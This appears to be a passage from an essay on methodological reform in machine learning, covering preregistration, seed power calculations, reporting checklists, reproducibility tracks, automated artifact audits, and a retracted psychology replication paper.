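Søgaard and colleagues answered with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, one for preregistration and one against. The sceptic's best argument is that psychologists register a plan before the data exist, while machine-learning researchers usually work with a public dataset on which hundreds of others have already published scores, so a "prediction" may come from results the researcher has seen. Accepting only plans written before the data existed would allow one preregistered study per dataset. The other philosopher replies that a rule that pushed people to make new test sets would be good. That is true, but it would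 make preregistration much more work in machine learning than in psychology, where every study includes new data anyway. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest a compromise that takes less work, in which researchers explore freely on existing data and then preregister a single follow-up on a new test set.

The sceptic also argues that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. One network that improves is enough to show that a technique can help, while showing that it never helps would mean trying every network and dataset. Reviewers who reject negative results may therefore not be biased. This argument applies to sweeping negative claims, but a good plan tests a narrow claim, such as "This layer adds at least 0.2 points to this network on these five collections", which is about as easy to refute as to support.

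Another worry is that preregistration would let researchers claim an idea before doing any work on it. If one laboratory registers a study and never finishes it, others may avoid the topic. Keeping registrations private until publication removes this problem, but two laboratories may then unknowingly do the same experiment.

Søgaard and colleagues recommend preregistration only where errors are dangerous, for example in programs that support medical or legal decisions. A false result in a drug trial can kill people. In language research, they argue, it mostly wastes computing time, and others soon correct it because code and papers are open. The argument about harm is persuasive, but the claim about quick correction is less so. Openness made it possible to discover that simple methods could beat NeuMF on its own datasets, but the discovery was slow, and recommender researchers meanwhile kept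 using NeuMF as a state-of-the-art baseline.

### Experiments on finished models

Preregistration fits machine learning most easily in experiments that resemble psychology. Vaccaro focuses on those that give a language model a task designed for human participants. To show how much freedom researchers have, she simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of people to give higher estimates after seeing a high number. She ran 2,430 versions that differed in the model, the instructions, the question, the way the number appeared and the treatment of odd answers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and truthfully report a consistent effect across all three.

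Vaccaro's preregistration template asks for the exact version of each model, the full wording of every prompt, and the rule for handling refusals. It also asks how many wordings the researcher tried while preparing the study. Economists led by John Horton had argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro concludes that the low cost makes preregistration more important, because trying many versions becomes more tempting and harder to detect.

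Vaccaro is right about the temptation, but quick, cheap experiments also weaken preregistration as a remedy. Recruiting a few hundred people takes weeks and produces payment records and ethics forms. Someone studying a language model can get the answer, register the plan that evening and rerun the experiment the next morning as if it were new. The template includes a statement that data collection has not begun, but outsiders would find this very hard to check. Vaccaro also suggests registering a whole set of models and prompts and reporting the result for every one. This depends less on honesty, is practical when runs are so cheap, and leaves much less room for selective reporting.

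### What would a plan for a new training method contain?

Training runs are expensive, so a plan for a training method has to be more selective. Suppose a team's photograph classifier did 0.4 percentage points better in pilot runs when it was trained on easy photographs first, and the team wants to know whether the gain is real. A useful plan would settle the following in advance.

| Choice | Entry in the plan | Liberty it removes |
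|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Names of the baselines, including the best simple one | Leaving out a baseline that wins |
| Tuning | One search program and 50 attempts for every method | Tuning only the new method |
| Data | Photograph collections the team has never used | Reporting only the collections where the method wins |
| Runs | 25 listed seeds per method and a rule for crashed runs | Keeping the lucky seeds |
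| Verdict | An interval for the gain and the smallest gain worth having | Calling any positive number a success |

The number of seeds comes from a power calculation. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between one run of each method has a standard deviation of about 0.71 points (0.5 × √2). For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points at the usual threshold, the team needs:

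runs per method = (2.8 × 0.71 / 0.4)² ≈ 25

Adding 50 tuning attempts for each of the two methods brings the total to 150 training runs per collection. Showing that the gain exceeds 0.2 points, not just zero, would take about 100 seeds per method.

The plan cannot cover the trial and error that led to the method, which has already happened and belongs in the paper as exploration. The plan also should not fix the hyperparameter values, since nobody knows the best ones yet. Bell and Kampman suggest registering the range of values and the search procedure instead. The team must also be free to fix a bug, as long as it reruns both methods and reports doing so. The plan can include rules for some surprises, similar to Vaccaro's staged plans. For example, if more than five of the 50 attempts fail to train at all, the team halves the highest learning rate for every method and restarts the search.

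When a model is so large that its makers can train it only once, most of the table does not apply, because there are no seeds to list and no tuned baselines. The plan could still name the tests that will be used to judge the model, and outside reviewers could object before the money is spent. Although sceptical, Søgaard and colleagues think very large training runs might be worth registering for this reason.

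### Checklists, badges and code policies

Disclosure rules target a simpler fault, which is that papers omit what others need to check the results. Psychologists found that a small reward could encourage disclosure. After *Psychological Science* began to print a badge on papers with open data, the share of its papers that made their data available rose from 3% to 39%, according to figures that Bell and Kampman repeat. The Institute for Replication's later check of the same journal showed that open data do not guarantee that a result can be reproduced.

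The main experiment in machine learning was the reproducibility programme of the 2019 NeurIPS conference, led by Joelle Pineau, then at McGill University and Facebook. It combined the checklist already described, a policy that requested but did not require code, and a challenge to reproduce accepted papers. According to the programme's report, the share of accepted papers with code rose from just under half in 2018 to nearly three-quarters in 2019. Because sharing was already becoming more common, it is impossible to say which part of the programme contributed to the increase, or whether any did.

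Coakley and colleagues tried to separate the effect of checklists from the existing trend towards better reporting. NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019, two other large conferences followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR has had an optional statement since 2022. For seven kinds of information at each of the five conferences, the researchers compared the yearly rate of improvement before and after these changes. Improvement was faster afterwards in 15 of the 35 cases, slightly fewer than the 17 or 18 expected if the checklists had made no difference. Descriptions of hardware were an exception. At NeurIPS, the share of papers that included one grew by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 11.7 afterwards. Perhaps a checklist works best for information that authors had not thought to include and can add in one sentence.

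This is decent evidence that checklists did not transform the field, but they may still have helped. The test measures changes in slope, so it could miss a one-time jump in the year a checklist was introduced. Some of the trends had little room to rise, since 91% of papers used open data by 2024. ICML had had its checklist for only two years. Researchers also submit to all five conferences, so habits learned at NeurIPS may have raised the figures elsewhere before the other conferences introduced checklists.

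A deeper problem with checklists is that authors fill them in themselves. *REFORMS* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and 17 others, is a checklist of 32 questions for scientists in other fields who use machine learning, with particular attention to leakage. But the civil-war researchers did not know that their way of filling gaps in the data leaked information, and they might well have answered in good faith that nothing had leaked. The questions could also have made them look again. Nineteen experts agreed on the list, which is a good reason to try it, but researchers would have to compare papers written with and without it to find out whether it prevents errors.

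Well-written answers can also impress a reader more than they should. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, recount that an AI assistant judged the answers on NeurIPS checklists more favourably after researchers rewrote the explanations but left the papers unchanged.

Benjelloun and colleagues want to replace prose descriptions of experiments with machine-readable ones. Each description lists the data, the expected output and the measure, and an AI agent uses it to write its own version of the experiment. They have tried this on only five benchmark papers. In a related step, NeurIPS has since 2026 required anyone submitting a dataset to its evaluations and datasets track to attach machine-readable information about responsible use (NeurIPS, 2026). A program can easily detect whether this information is missing,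 but not whether it is wrong.

### Rewarding people who check

Psychologists organised joint replications because a single laboratory had little to gain from running one alone. The results changed their colleagues' methods more than how they cited earlier work. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) examined papers that other teams had tried to replicate, drawn from psychology, economics and general science journals. Only about 12% of later citations to the papers that failed to replicate mentioned the failure.

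Machine learning has had its own organised effort since 2018, when Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR. Participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results. Many were students, and the University of Amsterdam based a course on the challenge. The organisers soon found that whether a paper could be reproduced was the least interesting outcome. They came to prefer reports that tested a claim in new settings, and kept looking for ways to reward the work, as NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes. They moved publication to a better-known journal, TMLR, in 2023 and held a separate conference at Princeton in 2025.

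In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argue for a stronger reform and list award-winning papers that other researchers had contested. One, which won a prize at ICML in 2022, presented a way of condensing training data that was supposed to protect people's privacy without any trade-off. In a preprint, which carried less authority than the prize, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the conclusion.

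Other criticisms are hardly visible in the literature. A researcher who noticed that a new optimiser had beaten a badly tuned baseline said so on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, believing that the field would not value one. One formally published critique has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises.

The proposed track would judge a critique on its rigour and on the importance of the work it challenges. It would link each critique to the original paper and involve that paper's authors in the review. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided calling it a reproducibility track because a reproduction can confirm every number in a paper whose conclusion is wrong. They included a sample submission, in which they argued that the evidence in a paper ICLR had chosen for a talk in 2025 did not support the paper's central claim.

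There are reasonable objections to a track for criticism. The main conferences already accept important critiques, and Agarwal and colleagues won an award for their study of reinforcement learning. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that the study appeared only after the field had spent years on improvements that may not have existed. A track for criticism could also attract petty or hostile submissions. Critics also make mistakes. One team reported that a defence against manipulated images did not work, but later found errors in its own experiments and had to revise the refutation. During the 2026 contest to reproduce ICML papers, the organisers withdrew a claim that a result was false, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

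If only successful refutations earn a publication, critics have the same reason to search for a failure that authors have to search for a success, and they can choose the dataset, the settings and when to stop. A critique track could guard against this by accepting critiques based on their plans, before the results are known, as reviewers in psychology did with the revised plans in *Many Labs 5*.

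As of late 2026, no large machine-learning conference appears to have created a track for refutations. NeurIPS came closest when it made the Reproducibility Challenge an official track of its 2026 conference, five years after Bell and Kampman had suggested something similar. The track accepted 16 papers for presentation in Sydney that December. It is open to confirmations as well as failures to reproduce results, which avoids the bias towards refutation.

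The track is still cautious. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a study must first be accepted at TMLR, and it does not appear in the conference's own proceedings. The call recommends sharing code but does not require it, which is odd for a track about reproducibility. It also covers only claims published since 2025, so a study of an old baseline like NeuMF would not qualify. Sixteen papers are very few compared with the about 27,000 submissions NeurIPS received in 2025, but they may have more influence than their number suggests if they show younger researchers that this work is valued.

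Smaller outlets include ICLR's blog post track. Its organisers complain that a noisy review process rewards overselling. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP invites papers on failed methods, faulty measures and invalid comparisons.

### Conferences that run the code

Software engineers have long routinely examined the code and data behind papers, but the work is so laborious that they do it only once, for a subset of papers (Baek and Pradel, 2026, *Artisan*). By 2026, some smaller conferences had adopted automated checks. A conference on AI agents made the check optional and invited only authors whose papers it had accepted (ACM CAIS, *Artifact Evaluation*). MLSys, which covers the engineering of machine-learning systems, had an agent examine code and then let authors explain or fix the problems it found.

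STAI-X 2026 went further by keeping a paper out of its proceedings until the authors had dealt with every problem. Dong and colleagues describe the process for its 36 papers. Authors filled in a form for each table and figure, giving the command that produces it, the expected result and anything that would prevent a full rerun. An agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each of the 133 results, a second agent reviewed its findings, and people decided which problems to send to the authors.

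The agents obtained fresh output for 48 results and failed for 85. In 68 of the 85 failures, they decided that the authors had nothing to fix, typically because the data were private or the experiment took too long. Three of the 48 successful runs revealed a problem. Ten papers received a total of 20 requests, for instance about missing code or a mismatch between code and paper. The authors answered, and the reviewers eventually closed all 20, although nobody had fully reproduced some of the results.

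This is probably the most useful version of a checklist so far, because an audit tests the answers. The audit's findings also depend on those answers. Dong and colleagues reran the audit on the ten papers with problems, three times with the completed forms and three times with blank ones. The agents asked for action on 58% of results with the completed forms and 72% with blank ones. The authors' explanations may have prevented misunderstandings, or they may have led the agents to drop valid complaints. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because nobody independently established which complaints were valid. An author who declares that only part of a result can be reproduced will face fewer questions than one who says all of it can be but leaves out a file.

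The agents spent 6.3 hours in total running commands, less than three minutes per result. Any conference could run checks this short, but three minutes is not enough to train a large network or retune a baseline.

### A retracted success story

In November 2023 psychology seemed to have proof that its reforms worked. John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. His co-authors included Nosek, who had organised the 100 replications, and Leif Nelson, one of the three people behind the Beatles study. Four laboratories each produced four new findings and confirmed them using preregistration, full disclosure of methods and samples of around 1,500 people. They then replicated one another's findings. The replications reached significance 86% of the time, compared with about half in earlier projects,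 and the effects hardly shrank. Protzko and colleagues attributed these results to the practices the laboratories had used.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected that the design could not support this conclusion. The laboratories had used the same practices for every finding, so there was no comparison group. They had also chosen which pilot results to take forward. An effect that has just shown up clearly among 1,500 people will normally show up again among another 1,500, with or without a registered plan.

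The critics also compared the paper with the project's earlier documents. The project had set out to study the "decline effect", the tendency of some findings to weaken with each repetition. The team said in the paper that it had preregistered its analyses, but the plans did not include the replication rate that gave the paper its title. In September 2024 the journal retracted the paper, citing the false statements about preregistration, outcomes chosen by people who had seen the data, and incomplete reporting. All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements but disputed the other criticisms. The editors invited them to submit a new manuscript.

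Without this paper, the case for the whole package of reforms rests on less direct evidence, such as the contrast between ordinary articles and registered reports. The 86% may fairly describe those 16 findings, but testing whether the reforms caused it would require assigning some teams to use them and others not to, then replicating the results of both. The episode also supports one of the reforms, making study documents available, because critics used those documents to show that even leading reformers had misdescribed their own plans.

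### Do reforms need proofs?

Devezer had made a broader argument with Danielle Navarro, Joachim Vandekerckhove and Erkan Buzbas in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021). They complained that reformers often promote a rule because it sounds sensible, without stating the conditions under which it would work. They want reformers to express such claims mathematically, then prove them or find out where they fail.

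How often a result replicates depends on sample size and the quality of the method, as well as on whether the result is true. This bears on one claim they examine, that replication separates true results from false ones. The coin guesser with a real but modest gift would fail most tests of 20 guesses, so a true result can repeatedly fail to replicate. A false result can also replicate consistently, as when a bathroom scale reads two kilos too heavy every morning.

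They also reject the belief that researchers can never validly test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it. Such a test can be valid if the calculation accounts for the first look at the data. Suppose someone tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of a false positive is 64%. If the researcher discloses all 20 and lowers the threshold to 0.0025, that chance falls to just under 5%, even without preregistration.

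So an honest record of the search can sometimes replace a plan, but machine-learning researchers seldom have such a record. They develop a new method through months of adjustments that they only partly remember, and nobody knows what threshold would correct for those adjustments. With a new test set or a registered follow-up, they can test the method without reconstructing that history.

The demand for proof also has limits. Mathematics can show what would happen if researchers behaved in a certain way, but not whether they do. Simmons and colleagues could simulate how their four liberties affect the false-positive rate, but not how often psychologists take all four. It also seems reasonable to ask for less proof when a reform is less burdensome. Posting finished code takes an afternoon and rarely does harm. Requiring 150 more runs for every new training method would shut out poorer laboratories,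 so that rule should need much stronger proof before it is adopted.

### When the comparison or the measure is poor

Openness has already exposed some unfair comparisons. SpectralCF's inventors had published their test set, so Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could show that the method owed its lead to an unusual test set. Public code let researchers find the bugs that had weakened the baselines for mixed training methods. In both cases, though, other people had to suspect a problem and spend time and computing power checking for it. Vaccaro adds that published code reproduces only the authors' final approach, not the ones they tried and abandoned.

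Preregistration does not make a comparison fair, because the preregistered plan can name a weak baseline. Registered reports can address this problem because reviewers see the choice of baselines while the authors can still add a stronger one. This may be their main benefit for machine learning, more than the protection against publication bias that psychologists value.

None of these reforms repairs a bad measure. BBQ scores would still follow reasoning ability more closely than social bias if the code were public, the plan registered and the model tested a hundred times. A rerun uses the same questions, so it repeats the mistake. A registered plan can, however, commit researchers to a second measure and to a result that would count against their claim. A company that says it has made its model less biased could predict, before testing, that the BBQ score will rise, that scores on a differently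 designed bias test will rise with it, and that scores on reasoning benchmarks will stay the same. If the reasoning scores rose and the scores on the other bias test did not, the company would have to withdraw the claim.
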